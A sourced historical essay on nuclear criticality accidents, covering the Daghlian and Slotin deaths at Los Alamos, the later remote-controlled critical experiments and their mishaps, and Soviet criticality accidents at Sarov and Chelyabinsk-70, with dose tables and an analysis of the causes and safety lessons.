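The Nuclear Museum's biography of Daghlian says he went back alone "in violation of safety protocols". The accounts closest to the laboratory do not clearly support this. Hempelmann's account mentions that he ignored the schedule, and Hayes writes that he was alone except for the guard, but neither cites a rule against working alone. Hayes lists a two-person minimum among the regulations that followed the accident, and Malenfant also dates the ban on solo work to after it. There may have been an earlier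 custom or spoken instruction, but the evidence that Daghlian broke a written rule is weak.

After the accident a special committee reviewed all work in which fissile material might become critical. Hayes gives the seven regulations that resulted:

1. Only people on an approved list could do the work, and a separate list named those who could lead it.
2. At least two people had to be present, not counting guards, and there was also an upper limit.
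3. The group had to plan the experiment beforehand, including what to do in every contingency.
4. At least two instruments had to be running, each making the neutron intensity clearly audible.
5. Only one person at a time could change the assembly, slowly and in a way that was easy to reverse.
6. No building could hold two potentially critical assemblies at once.
7. All the operators had to agree that the procedure was safe, and work had to stop if anyone disagreed.

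The fifth rule is the most relevant to the cause of the accident. Read strictly, it would have forbidden anyone to hold a heavy brick over a nearly critical core, because nobody can reverse a fall quickly enough. But the experimenters had to judge for themselves what was easy to reverse, and Daghlian may well have thought that he could easily pull back a brick he was holding.

The second rule might have prevented the accident indirectly, since a colleague could have persuaded Daghlian to wait until morning. But a second person could not have caught the brick and would also have received a dose. Audible counters help an experimenter who is watching the work, but Daghlian had already noticed the rising count.

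Hayes says that the committee wanted to make another accident less severe as well as less likely. Yet none of the seven rules kept people at a distance or required an automatic shutdown. A shutdown device would have been too slow to stop the first spike, but it could have shortened the reaction that probably continued for seconds afterward.

### Why the laboratory continued by hand

According to Hayes, the laboratory gave substantial thought to remote control as a long-term programme, but people disagreed about whether to go ahead. Some design and construction followed over the next few months. In May 1946 the laboratory still did not consider the devices reliable enough to take over the work.

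According to Hempelmann and colleagues, the physicists feared that a remote mechanism might fail and cause a small but serious nuclear explosion. They thought a careful person standing beside the assembly could do the experiment with very little exposure. They could also point to hundreds of such experiments that had gone well.

The fear of a mechanical failure was reasonable. If a machine jammed with the parts together, nobody would be close enough to separate them by hand, which is how Daghlian had ended his own reaction. But this was a reason to build a machine whose parts separate when it fails, and the Dragon's operators had already worked from behind concrete, 40 feet away. Adapting that approach would have taken some effort, because the Dragon repeated one fixed movement, while an experimenter with bricks changed the arrangement at every step.

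The safety record was a weaker argument. Even if "hundreds" meant nearly a thousand experiments, the two fatal accidents would be about one in every 500. That is a high risk for a small group who repeat the work many times, and a long run of successes would not have revealed it.

Malenfant judges that management was negligent in failing to see the need for effective safety controls. Hayes is milder, writing that the laboratory considered the new regulations adequate but that they "depended on the fallibility of individuals observing them". Slotin, who co-wrote the report on Daghlian's accident, became leader of the critical assemblies group in late 1945, and the work continued by hand.

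## The Slotin accident of 21 May 1946

Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring the same plutonium core almost to the critical point. He was lowering a beryllium shell over it by hand, using a screwdriver to hold one side open. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and the resulting burst of radiation killed him nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived.

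Slotin was a 35-year-old Canadian physicist who had assembled the core for the Trinity test. By 1946 he wanted to return to peacetime research. In a March letter quoted in *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* (Zeilig, 2016), he called himself one of the few "experienced bomb putter-togetherers" left at Los Alamos. He was about to leave for Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, where the military was preparing Operation Crossroads, the first nuclear tests after the war. After that he planned to go back to the University of Chicago. The physicist Alvin Graves was going to take over his work.

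### Two shells and a screwdriver

The accident happened at 3:20 p.m. in a sunlit laboratory in Pajarito Canyon. The reflector this time was beryllium, a light metal that scatters neutrons well. The core sat in a lower hemisphere 13 inches across, and an upper hemisphere 9 inches across fitted over the top. Earlier work had shown that this pair of shells would make the core critical, so Slotin had to keep a gap between them.

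According to Hempelmann and colleagues, Slotin rested the upper shell on aluminium spacers one inch thick, with a small neutron source in place. He then put his left thumb into an opening at the top of the shell to hold it, removed the spacers, and let one edge of the shell rest on the lower hemisphere. He slid a screwdriver under the opposite edge and began to work it outwards, slowly narrowing the gap. When the screwdriver slipped, the upper shell dropped into place.

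The upper beryllium hemisphere had only a fraction of an inch to fall. A quarter-inch drop takes less than four hundredths of a second, about a fifth of the time a person needs to react.

Slotin presumably removed the shims because a one-inch gap kept the core too far below critical for a good demonstration. Thinner shims would have let him bring the core closer to critical while still stopping the shell from closing. Zeilig writes that the laboratory had developed two tiny spacers for this purpose after Daghlian's accident, but that Slotin preferred a more hands-on approach. Because Zeilig calls the spacers tiny, they may not have been the one-inch shims that Slotin removed.

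A narrative by Burt Sauer in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* gives another version of the slip. In it, Slotin was using the screwdriver to pry the shells apart and remove a spacer when the lower shell tilted and all the spacers fell out. Sauer relied on the security guard, Patrick Cleary, who was probably a poor witness to the details of the assembly. *The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) quotes a statement Cleary gave eight days after the accident, in which he admitted that he had not known what the sphere was. In both versions, the assembly had spacers at first and Slotin was responsible for their removal.

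Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, thought the basic arrangement was wrong. In a 1993 letter to Zeilig, he wrote that Slotin should have fixed the upper part in place and raised the lower part towards it, so that any slip would have separated them. According to Schreiber, Slotin knew this but thought he could get by with the simpler method.

### Why he gave the demonstration that day

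The laboratory had not scheduled an experiment for that afternoon. According to Hempelmann and colleagues, Slotin was introducing Graves to his new duties and decided that an impromptu test would be the best way to do it. Wellerstein interprets the witness accounts to mean that Graves asked to see how the work was done and Slotin added the demonstration to whatever else they were doing.

Slotin may have been checking the core while training Graves. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, wrote shortly after the accident that the core had been getting "its final check" before Crossroads. Neither task required Slotin to find a new critical mass or to have an audience.

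### Who was in the room and what dose they received

Cleary, Schreiber and four other members of the laboratory were in the room with Slotin and Graves. None of them was wearing a film badge. The badges were in a lead box about 100 feet away.

Hankins and Hansen (1968), in *Revised Dose Estimates for the Criticality Excursion at Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory*, worked out where each person had been standing and used the radioactive sodium in their blood to recalculate their doses. McLaughlin and colleagues list eight doses in rem without saying who received which. The table pairs the two sets of figures in order of size.

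| Person | Distance from the core (metres) | Dose in rad (Hankins and Hansen) | Dose in rem (McLaughlin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotin | 0.4 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Graves | 1.0 | 183 | 360 |
| Man who later declined medical follow-up | 1.5 | 85 | 250 |
| Technician, aged 54 | 1.8 | 56 | 160 |
| Cleary | 2.4 | 22 | 110 |
| Graduate, aged 23 | 2.4 to 4 | 9 to 22 | 65 |
| Schreiber | 5.0 | 9.7 | 47 |
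| Another man, aged 23 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 37 |

If each rad of neutrons is counted as two rem, as in Daghlian's case, Hankins and Hansen's figures come to about 2,100 rem for Slotin and 350 for Graves, which agrees well with the other list. The agreement is worse for those further from the core, with about 160 rem instead of 250 for the third man and 15 instead of 37 for the last. The smaller doses are therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, though this matters little for understanding what happened to the people who received them.

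The estimate of Slotin's neutron dose also changed, from the laboratory's 386 rad in 1948 to Hankins and Hansen's 1,000. The dose was hard to estimate from the radioactive sodium in his blood because the amount of sodium depends on the energy of the neutrons as well as the dose. One rad of slower neutrons can produce about twelve times as much as one rad of fast neutrons. By the 1960s physicists could calculate the energies of the neutrons that had escaped from this assembly, so they could interpret the old blood measurements more accurately. Hankins and Hansen still allowed for errors of 15 to 20%, in addition to errors in counting the radioactivity.

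Hankins and Hansen had the most trouble working out where the 23-year-old graduate had been. The first investigators had placed him behind Slotin, where he could not have seen the assembly, but he had seen the blue glow. Hankins and Hansen argued from the radioactivity of his blood, his urine and the coins in his pocket that he was probably further away.

### What Slotin's quick reaction could change

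Slotin threw the upper shell to the floor. By then the excursion had produced about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, around a third of the number in Daghlian's accident. McLaughlin and colleagues calculate that this total is consistent with a core about 10 cents above prompt critical, if Slotin separated the parts in less than a second, perhaps less than half a second.

The 10 cents is a rough figure, because investigators had to estimate the number of fissions from the gamma rays the core was still giving off hours later. The five estimates in the 1948 Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory report span a tenfold range, from 4.4 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ fissions.

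As in Daghlian's accident, the first spike ended long before Slotin could move his hand, and he received part of his dose from it. He cut short the weaker reaction that followed by lifting the shell.

This probably mattered most to Graves. McLaughlin and colleagues calculated that a reaction of this kind lasting several seconds would have produced about 10¹⁶ fissions. If everyone had stayed where they were, their doses would have roughly tripled. Graves would have received more than 1,000 rem and almost certainly died, and one or two of the others might have died too. The two men five metres away would have received at most 110 to 140 rem, which people usually survive, and they could have reduced their dose by running.

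General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote to Slotin that his quick action had saved the lives of seven co-workers. Slotin probably did save Graves, but the figure of seven is too high. His part in ending the reaction was also not entirely clear at the time. Philip Morrison, a physicist and friend of Slotin's who worked on the dose calculations, wrote on 3 June that "we are not quite sure what stopped the reaction".

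Zeilig also writes that Slotin used his body to shield the other men. Hempelmann and colleagues find that Slotin's body partly shielded Graves, whose head, neck, upper torso and right arm received more radiation than the rest of him. But this was because of where the two men were already standing, since Slotin had no time to step in front of anyone before the first spike.

### The minutes after the burst

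Everyone left quickly. Cleary ran out of the building and, once a military policeman had unlocked the gate, ran about 1,000 feet up a hill. The scientists called him back so they could sketch where each person had been, and doctors later used the sketch to estimate doses. Cleary then had to stay and guard the plutonium until another guard relieved him.

Slotin asked for the film badges to be put on the assembly, and Schreiber went back in to do it. He went in again to fetch his colleagues' coats. The badges were of little use because the neutrons had all escaped in the burst, and Schreiber increased his dose by going near the core. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory used the story in its 1948 report to warn people to get as far away as possible after an accident.

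### Slotin's illness and death

Slotin vomited soon after leaving the building. At the hospital he apologised to Graves and said he thought his own chance of living was less than 50%.

For the first three days Slotin was in fairly good spirits, with painful hands and one or two attacks of nausea. Morrison described the rest of the illness in letters to friends, which the Los Alamos Historical Society has published. On about the fourth day Slotin's stomach and intestines stopped working. His fever stayed above 103°F from the fifth day, and by the sixth he had almost no white blood cells. He became delirious on the eighth day and died at 11 a.m. on 30 May. His parents were in Los Alamos when he died. The hospital had mistakenly put him in the room where Daghlian had died.

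Hempelmann and colleagues classify Slotin's illness as the gastrointestinal form of acute radiation sickness, in which a very large dose destroys the lining of the gut. This form kills faster than the bone-marrow form that Daghlian had, which explains why Slotin died in nine days and Daghlian in 25.

### The survivors

Graves was weak for six months and lost some of his hair, but he recovered and later directed American nuclear tests. He developed cataracts and an underactive thyroid. He had a heart attack in 1955 and a fatal one about ten years later. Hempelmann and colleagues suggest that radiation may have damaged his thyroid, raising his cholesterol and contributing to the first heart attack. But Graves had mildly high blood pressure before the accident, and his father had a heart attack in his early forties.

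The 54-year-old technician had no immediate symptoms and was taking 20-mile hikes again within two weeks. He died at 83, with severe anaemia and an infection of the heart. Cleary was killed in the Korean War. The two men who had stood furthest away were in excellent health in 1978.

The 23-year-old graduate became a business executive and was well until 1964, when doctors diagnosed acute leukaemia. He died the next year, aged 42. Hempelmann and colleagues think radiation probably caused his leukaemia and that of the guard in Daghlian's accident. They point to studies of Japanese bomb survivors in which neutrons appeared to be 30 to 50 times as effective as gamma rays at causing leukaemia. But his dose was among the lowest in the room, and the men who received higher doses did not develop the disease. Hempelmann and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few people.

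### Why an expert took the risk

Slotin knew the danger. He had co-written the report on Daghlian's accident, spent many hours at Daghlian's bedside, and helped carry out the rerun in October 1945.

Some people who knew Slotin blamed the accident on his character. Karl Morgan, a radiation safety specialist, had worked with him at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Morgan told Zeilig in 1993 that Slotin once stripped to his shorts and dived into a reactor's water tank to adjust an experiment at the bottom, because he did not want to wait for the weekend shutdown. Morgan compared him to a cowboy but also called him "a good experimental scientist".

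Robert Brode, a physicist at Berkeley, was harsher, writing in September 1946 that Slotin had been negligent and that the experiment lacked automatic safeguards largely because Slotin had insisted they were unnecessary. Brode's account was secondhand, and Morgan was remembering an event from almost 50 years earlier. But Brode wrote within four months of the accident, and his letter is consistent with Schreiber's description of the method.

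Enrico Fermi reportedly warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he continued. Zeilig, the New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) and Wellerstein's *The Third Core's Revenge* (2013) all repeat the story, but none gives a first-hand source. Fermi may well have said something like it, but the remark is weak evidence of how the laboratory saw the risk at the time.

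Recklessness also doesn't explain why the others let him do it. Slotin had performed the experiment several times before, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Death of Louis Slotin*, and repeated success can make a dangerous method look safe. If the screwdriver slipped on average once in every 50 demonstrations, for example, observers would still have about a four in five chance of seeing ten in a row without a slip.

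Slotin's status probably mattered as well. Schreiber wrote that several colleagues knew about the demonstrations but did not realise until too late that the method was unsafe: "After all, he was the expert in this work." This may be partly an excuse, since Schreiber was a physicist and the screwdriver was in plain view. But people who had come to learn from Slotin may well have felt it was not their place to correct him.

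The rules the laboratory wrote after Daghlian's death should have prevented the accident. They required a full plan, which is hard to reconcile with an impromptu demonstration. They also required changes to be easily reversible, but the shell would close if Slotin lost control of it. Any operator could have stopped the work by objecting, but that meant challenging the leader of the group, who had more experience than anyone else present.

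Haste explains less of the accident. Morrison called the demonstration "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment", and Slotin had a deadline because he and the core were both due to leave for the Pacific. The deadline helps explain why he taught Graves that afternoon without a plan, but not why he used a screwdriver, since putting in thinner shims would have taken very little time.

A remote machine would have kept all eight people away from the core, but the laboratory did not yet have one that it trusted, so Slotin stood beside the core and worked by hand. He could still have worked much more safely, either by using shims to stop the shell or by raising the lower half to meet the upper. Because he did neither, one slip was enough to make the core prompt critical.

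The most convincing explanation combines habit and authority. Slotin's method had always worked, and others relied on him to say whether it was safe. The written rules did not provide for anyone outside the experiment to check him.

### How it differed from Daghlian's accident

Daghlian was measuring how much reflector would make the core critical, while Slotin was demonstrating something the laboratory already knew, so Slotin had less to gain from going close to the critical point. He could have shown Graves the hand movements safely with a mock core of ordinary metal, though not the rising neutron count.

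Daghlian had only a guard with him, whereas several people were in the room with Slotin. Their presence did not help Slotin, and it meant that more people were exposed to radiation. A second person can improve safety by questioning the plan before work starts, but this is difficult when there is no plan.

Both accidents had the same physical fault. Each man was holding a piece of reflector above the core by hand, and the assembly would become more reactive if the piece fell. After the first accident, the laboratory made rules about how people should behave but kept using this arrangement.

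### The end of hand assembly

Los Alamos stopped assembling critical masses by hand after Slotin's accident. The New Yorker reports a halt to all criticality work, while APS News and Schreiber describe an end to hands-on experiments. These accounts are consistent if the laboratory stopped everything at first and resumed only when it could work by remote control. None of them gives the order's date or wording.

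The New Yorker quotes a memo from soon after the accident, which recommended remote control and "more liberal use of the inverse-square law". Under this law, radiation from a small source falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. On 21 May, Schreiber was 12.5 times as far from the core as Slotin, so the law predicts he would receive about 1/156 of Slotin's dose. By Hankins and Hansen's figures, he received about 1/113, with some neutrons reaching him after bouncing off the walls and floor.

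According to Schreiber, the laboratory immediately began work on a system that would keep operators about a quarter of a mile from the assembly. That is roughly a thousand times as far away as Slotin stood. By the inverse-square law, a burst that gave him 2,100 rem would give an operator at that distance about two thousandths of a rem, even without shielding.

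## Remote-controlled experiments at Los Alamos after 1946

The remote system went into service in April 1947, eleven months after Slotin's accident. The assembly building, which the physicists called the Kiva after the ceremonial chambers of the Hopi, stood in Pajarito Canyon, where Slotin had worked. The operators sat in an old shack a quarter of a mile away. Paxton, who led the critical experiments group from 1949 to 1975, counts eight occasions in the first three decades when an assembly at the site accidentally went prompt critical, or probably did, but none of them injured anyone.

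### Distance, simple machines and gravity

Los Alamos relied on distance to protect its operators from the plutonium, while Oak Ridge and later Hanford used thick walls, according to Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*. Los Alamos also chose ordinary machines that made only a few simple movements over robots that could imitate human hands (Paxton, 1983, *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site*). The laboratory decided that gravity was the most reliable safety device. It therefore designed many of the machines so that the moving part would fall away from the rest if the power failed, whereas in Daghlian's and Slotin's experiments gravity had pulled the parts together.

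The group began with tests that stayed well below critical, to find out how closely the military could store bomb cores without starting a chain reaction. For one series in 1947 the laboratory brought in the country's entire stockpile of cores, stacked them in a concrete vault that closed by remote control, and posted machine guns around the site.

About 18 months after the Kiva opened, the group brought an assembly called Topsy to criticality. A hydraulic lift raised its core of enriched uranium into a cavity in a thick reflector of natural uranium. Topsy was simple enough for theorists to calculate its behavior, so they could use its experimental results to check the computer methods they were developing for weapons and reactors. The group added a second kiva in the early 1950s and a third in 1960.

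### A run on the Comet machine

Comet was one of the simplest machines, a hydraulic lift with a fixed frame above it. In 1962 the group was using it to find the critical size of plutonium cylinders diluted with other metals. *Hazards Evaluation for the Los Alamos Critical Assembly Facility* (Geer, Koontz and colleagues, 1962) gives the rules for such experiments. The rules drew on nearly 15 years of experience, including several accidents.

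The crew first wrote a plan, which the chairman of the group's safety committee, the group leader and the division leader had to approve. At least two people then went into the kiva to load the machine. They stacked part of the plutonium on the lift and the rest on the frame above, with a neutron source inside and an audible counter running. They had to be sure that nothing they did by hand could raise the multiplication above 10, the level a metal sphere reaches at about three quarters of its critical mass.

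Before the run, the crew tested the scram monitors, cleared the area and shut the gate. One key worked both the gate and the machine. The crew chief turned it in the control room to switch on the power, and the switch held the key until someone turned the power off, so nobody could use it to open the gate while the machine had power. Horns sounded for five to ten seconds to warn anyone still inside. Interlocks kept the machine from starting unless the gate was shut, the monitors were on and the two parts were fully apart.

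The operator raised the lift by holding a switch, and the lift stopped as soon as he let go. The crew could watch on closed-circuit television. The first time the operator brought a new stack together, he had to pause at several known gaps and read the counters before going further. Once the multiplication (M) passed 10, the lift had to rise slowly enough that 1/M fell by no more than 0.005 a second, so raising M from 10 (1/M = 0.1) to 100 (1/M = 0.01) took at least 18 seconds.

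With the gap closed, the crew had one point for their plot of 1/M against the amount of plutonium. They lowered the lift, went back to the kiva, added metal and repeated the run. Each addition could at most halve 1/M. A crew that always added the maximum would get multiplications of 10, 20, 40 and 80. If the plot was accurate, each step would bring the assembly closer to critical without crossing it.

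The lift dropped if the neutron count on any monitor passed a preset limit. A machine with only one scram device had to stop at a multiplication of about 100. It needed a second scram device and a fine control rod to go critical. The crew normally limited power growth to a factor of about 2.7 every ten seconds.

The rules also required that a scram reduce reactivity continuously, after a scram at Los Alamos had increased it in 1951.

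### The scram of 1 February 1951

The group wanted to know how close together two pieces of enriched uranium could be under water before they went critical. One was a solid cylinder of 24.4 kilograms and the other a hollow cylinder of 38.5 kilograms. The experiment had three ways to shut down: compressed air quickly lifted the solid cylinder out of the water, a cadmium screen dropped, and the tank drained.

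The crew finished the last measurement at a multiplication of 65.5, still below critical, and scrammed the assembly. Paxton writes that they did this "as a flourish". The solid cylinder had been hanging slightly too low, so lifting it brought it level with the other one, and the two exchanged more neutrons. It also swung towards the other cylinder as it moved quickly through the water. The neutron counters jammed, and a cloud of vapour appeared on the television screen.

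At that multiplication, k was about 0.985, so the safety device must have added roughly three dollars of reactivity to make the uranium prompt critical. The cylinder would have been safe out of the water, but it had to pass through a more reactive position on the way out.

McLaughlin and colleagues put the total at about 10¹⁷ fissions, more than 30 times as many as in Slotin's accident. The uranium blistered slightly, nobody received a dose, and the group was using the area again two days later. McLaughlin and colleagues date the accident to 1 February, but the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971) dates it to 20 March.

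### Jemima and the missing graph

On 18 April 1952 a crew was building a cylinder of enriched uranium, called Jemima, from plates 267 millimetres across and 8 millimetres thick. They had safely raised six plates on the lift to meet three plates above, and then to meet four. Two people separately calculated from these steps, both incorrectly, that one more plate would be safe.

The regulations required the crew to plot the readings on a graph, but nobody did. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, a plot of 1/M shows clearly that the crew should not have tried 11 plates. A second calculation is a weak check if it can go wrong in the same way as the first. Drawing a line through the plotted points with a ruler would have been a different kind of check and taken very little time.

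When the stack went prompt critical, the lower plates were still coasting upwards and adding perhaps two or three dollars of reactivity a second. After a small first spike, the power probably settled at about 10¹⁷ fissions a second, where the expansion of the hot metal offset the reactivity the plates were adding. The automatic scram then pulled the stack apart. The total of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions implies that the power stayed at this level for only about a seventh of a second. The burst did no damage, and nobody received a dose.

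Around this time the Kiva was so busy that crews sometimes worked in three shifts, which Paxton presumes made them less alert. He does not connect this with the Jemima accident, though it may have contributed.

Another crew at the laboratory made a similar mistake in 1967, when the group had 20 years of experience and detailed written rules. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, they replaced the whole centre of a reactor mock-up at once instead of in steps, and then inserted the core without measuring the multiplication along the way. The change added about ten dollars of reactivity, though they had inferred from an earlier mock-up that it would make little difference. The assembly produced 4 × 10¹⁶ fissions, again without damage or a significant dose.

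### Lady Godiva's bursts and accidents

The group became more confident about deliberately going above prompt critical because expanding metal had limited the Jemima burst. They used Lady Godiva, a sphere of about 54 kilograms of enriched uranium in three sections, named for its lack of a reflector. By mid-1953 they were producing sharp bursts with it. A typical burst lasted a ten-thousandth of a second and produced about 10¹⁶ fissions, three times as many as the accident that killed Slotin.

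For each burst, the operators brought Godiva to critical and adjusted the control rods. They then lifted the top section to let the neutrons die away, lowered it again, and quickly inserted a rod worth slightly more than a dollar. The metal's expansion ended the burst before the scram, which took 40 milliseconds, about 400 times as long as the burst.

Paxton calls this work "the handsomest payoff of remote control". Biologists used the bursts to irradiate mice, monkeys and burros, and engineers used them to test instruments that had to withstand radiation from a nuclear explosion.

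Godiva had no neutron source apart from occasional spontaneous fissions in its uranium. Once assembled, it could therefore stay above critical briefly before a chain reaction started, while the counters showed almost nothing. To get enough neutrons for their measurements, the operators would set it to about 70 cents above critical and wait. On 3 February 1954, someone apparently added more reactivity by mistake during the wait. When a chain reaction did start, Godiva was 15 cents above prompt critical, 45 cents higher than intended. The burst of 5.6 × 10¹⁶ fissions slightly warped one piece of uranium and bent or broke several light steel supports, and repairs cost $600.

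On 12 February 1957, Godiva's operators were preparing to irradiate samples. They had just moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to the sphere, where it reflected neutrons back into the uranium. Either they underestimated this effect or the material slumped closer. They were aiming for 80 cents above critical, but Godiva reached 21 cents above prompt critical, 41 cents more than intended. The burst produced 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions, about 12 times the usual number. It was twice as large as the 1954 burst, although the reactivity was only six cents higher.

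The burst released as much energy as 1.7 pounds of high explosive. Only about 1.4% of that energy, equivalent to 0.024 pounds (11 grams) of explosive, went into throwing things apart. Most of the rest heated the uranium, and the centre of the burst rod came within about 100°C of melting. The burst tore uranium parts from the frame and knocked one to the floor. At first the gamma radiation 12 feet away was 7 roentgens (roughly 7 rem) an hour, so the crew waited two and a half days to clean up. Nobody detected gamma radiation above the normal background outside the building. The laboratory retired Godiva and built a sturdier successor.

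Paxton gives Godiva's total as about 1,000 bursts, and McLaughlin and colleagues say "well over 1,000". Its two accidents therefore amount to about one in every 500 bursts, or fewer if the second count is right. The crude rate of fatal accidents in hand assembly was about the same. Neither rate is precise, and the group's work with Godiva was far more dangerous, but these rates don't show that remote control made mistakes much rarer.

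Both Godiva accidents happened during preparation, when the operators expected to stay below prompt critical. As with the Dragon and the water tank in 1945, the operators were most careful about the step they knew to be dangerous, in this case the deliberate bursts. Those bursts could still have been risky. If three in every thousand had gone wrong on average, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through a thousand without an accident.

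### The eighth step at Livermore

On 26 March 1963, a crew at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California was raising a core of uranium cylinders in steps into a set of uranium rings surrounded by beryllium. The assembly stood in a heavily shielded vault. Seven measurements of neutron multiplication went well, and the eighth assembly also seemed normal. Then the crew heard a sound like an explosion, and after a few seconds they could see uranium melting and burning.

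The core was probably very slightly off centre and had lifted one or more of the rings. After the eighth step the rings settled into place, and the reactivity jumped. The counters had presumably been accurate, but they were measuring the assembly with the rings out of place, so a plot of their readings could not predict what would happen when the rings fell.

The reaction produced 3.8 × 10¹⁷ fissions, the most of any accident described so far in a critical experiment with metal. Someone standing beside the assembly might have noticed the lifted rings, but would almost certainly have received a fatal dose if the rings fell.

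| Accident | Cause | Fissions | Damage | Dose to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1 February 1951 | Scram moved two uranium masses closer together | 10¹⁷ | Slight blistering and oxidation | None |
| Jemima, 18 April 1952 | Calculation error, with no graph to reveal it | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | None | None |
| Lady Godiva, 3 February 1954 | Extra reactivity added by mistake during preparation | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | One piece warped, supports bent or broken | None |
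| Lady Godiva, 12 February 1957 | Graphite and polyethylene nearby reflected neutrons | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Uranium too badly warped and oxidised to repair | Not significant |
| Livermore, 26 March 1963 | Displaced rings settled into place | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | About 15 kg of uranium burned and 10 kg melted | At most 0.12 rem |

### The American casualty record

McLaughlin and colleagues list no deaths in American critical experiments after Slotin's. Some experimenters still received large doses of radiation, and criticality accidents killed people in other kinds of work.

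The most serious exposure in an experiment happened on 2 June 1952 at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, a crew was comparing new control rods in a water-filled assembly. The standard safety procedure before changing a rod was to insert all the rods and drain the water. This time the crew left the water in, and four people walked into the room. The leader climbed onto the platform and began to pull out the test rod by hand. When he had raised it about a foot, the core glowed blue and gave a muffled bang. He let go, and the rod fell back into place. The four received doses of between 12 and 190 rem.

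That burst produced 1.22 × 10¹⁷ fissions, almost exactly as many as Godiva's burst in 1957, when the operators were a quarter of a mile away and received no significant dose.

The three men who died at the SL-1 reactor in January 1961 were also working beside the core, and moving a control rod by hand caused that accident too. SL-1 was a working reactor, so their deaths do not count as critical experiment deaths.

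The Commission counts six criticality deaths in its own operations from 1943 to 1970, excluding licensed plants. The dead were Daghlian, Slotin, the three men at SL-1 and a chemical operator at Los Alamos. The laboratory had moved its experimenters away from the material, but its chemical workers still stood next to it. On 30 December 1958 the operator started a stirrer in a tank that held about ten times as much plutonium as it should have. He received at least 12,000 rem and died 35 hours later.

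Some tests at Los Alamos continued by hand. In December 1949, an employee checking new control rods lifted two of them out of a small reactor while almost all of its instruments were off. He didn't notice the power surge and received a radiation dose of 2.5 rem.

The record at Pajarito was much better. *Lest We Forget*, a letter to the editor of the Los Alamos Daily Post, reports 1.5 million working hours without a disabling injury between August 1948 and August 1973. A small radiation dose would not count as a disabling injury, but the accident reports also show no significant exposures from the remote experiments there.

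Distance gave the operators a wide margin of safety. In *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, Geer, Koontz and colleagues (1969) estimated from radiation measurements that it would take at least 10¹⁹ fissions to give someone just outside the control rooms 3 rem. The largest accident they considered was about the size of Livermore's. McLaughlin and colleagues list a larger one, of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ fissions, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in September 1968. A burst of that size would have delivered about 0.2 rem just outside the Pajarito control rooms.

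Remote control could not prevent a mistake in arithmetic, an overlooked reflector or a displaced ring. It probably also encouraged bolder experiments. The 1962 rules explicitly allowed more risk to equipment when the area was empty, and the group would hardly have fired a thousand prompt-critical bursts with people in the room.

Crews also needed protection when they went back to the machines. At Los Alamos, the crew had to cut the machine's power before they could use the key to open the gate, and the machines were designed to become safe when they lost power. The Argonne crew walked in while the water was still in the tank, and an interlock that kept the door shut until the tank had drained would have prevented all four exposures.

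## Russian accidents with and without people beside the assembly, 1953 to 1997

Soviet weapons laboratories also built remote-controlled machines in the 1950s, but people sometimes still worked beside assemblies that were close to critical. In one of the four accidents described here, the operator was in another room, and nobody received more than 2 rad. In the other three, people were standing at the machine; two survived severe radiation sickness and three died, the last in 1997.

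Three of the accidents happened at Sarov, a once-secret town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, whose weapons laboratory was code-named Arzamas-16. The fourth happened at Chelyabinsk-70, now Snezhinsk, in the Urals. The fullest account of all four comes from McLaughlin and colleagues, half of whom were Russian criticality specialists.

### Two accidents in the same building at Sarov

On 9 April 1953 an operator was running a machine called FKBN, a Russian abbreviation for "a physics neutron pile". The operator worked from the next room, controlling a hydraulic table that raised the lower part of an assembly towards a fixed upper part. The lower part held an 8-kilogram plutonium core and most of its natural uranium reflector.

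The table stopped rising when steel stops on the lower part touched the upper part. The operator fitted these stops by hand before each run, and their thickness set the final gap. The plan called for 10 millimetres, but he fitted 5-millimetre stops by mistake. He was working alone, against regulations, while most of the team was at lunch.

The assembly produced about 10¹⁶ fissions, as many as the accident that killed Daghlian. About 70 grams of plutonium melted and ran into a channel in the reflector. An alarm went off, and the operator pressed a button to lower the table. About two hours later he and his supervisor went in to look at the damage and received 1 and 1.6 rad while there.

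The investigators criticised the machine as well as the operator. FKBN had no fast gravity-driven scram, and they wrote that it was "not safeguarded against negligent operation". Sarov dismantled it and built successors with fast shutdown systems.

The accident of 11 March 1963 happened in the same building, on a machine called MSKS. It did have a gravity-driven scram, and its control panel was behind concrete. Staff were supposed to use it only for assemblies they had already measured on another machine in the building. The head of the facility and an operations engineer skipped that measurement. On 9 March they loaded about 17 kilograms of plutonium, with a lithium deuteride reflector, onto MSKS and ran their approach to critical there.

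Two days later they were adjusting the machine's lift with unauthorised attachments while the plutonium was still in place. The two parts of the assembly closed by accident. The men saw a flash and went straight to the control room, where the head of the facility lowered the table. The automatic scram had not worked because its detectors were not operating.

The assembly produced about half as many fissions as in 1953, but the head of the facility received about 370 rem and the engineer about 550. Both developed radiation sickness but eventually went back to work. The head of the facility lived another 26 years, and the engineer was still alive after 36, although his estimated dose was slightly higher than Daghlian's.

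### One change to a daytime assembly at Chelyabinsk-70

Chelyabinsk-70 had its own FKBN, modelled on the Sarov machine and in use since March 1958. According to *RFNC-VNIITF Physical Experimental Division and a Short Historical Sketch* (Voloshin, Pogrebov and Teryokhin, 1995), an electromagnet held up the machine's lower part, which fell away if an emergency signal cut the current.

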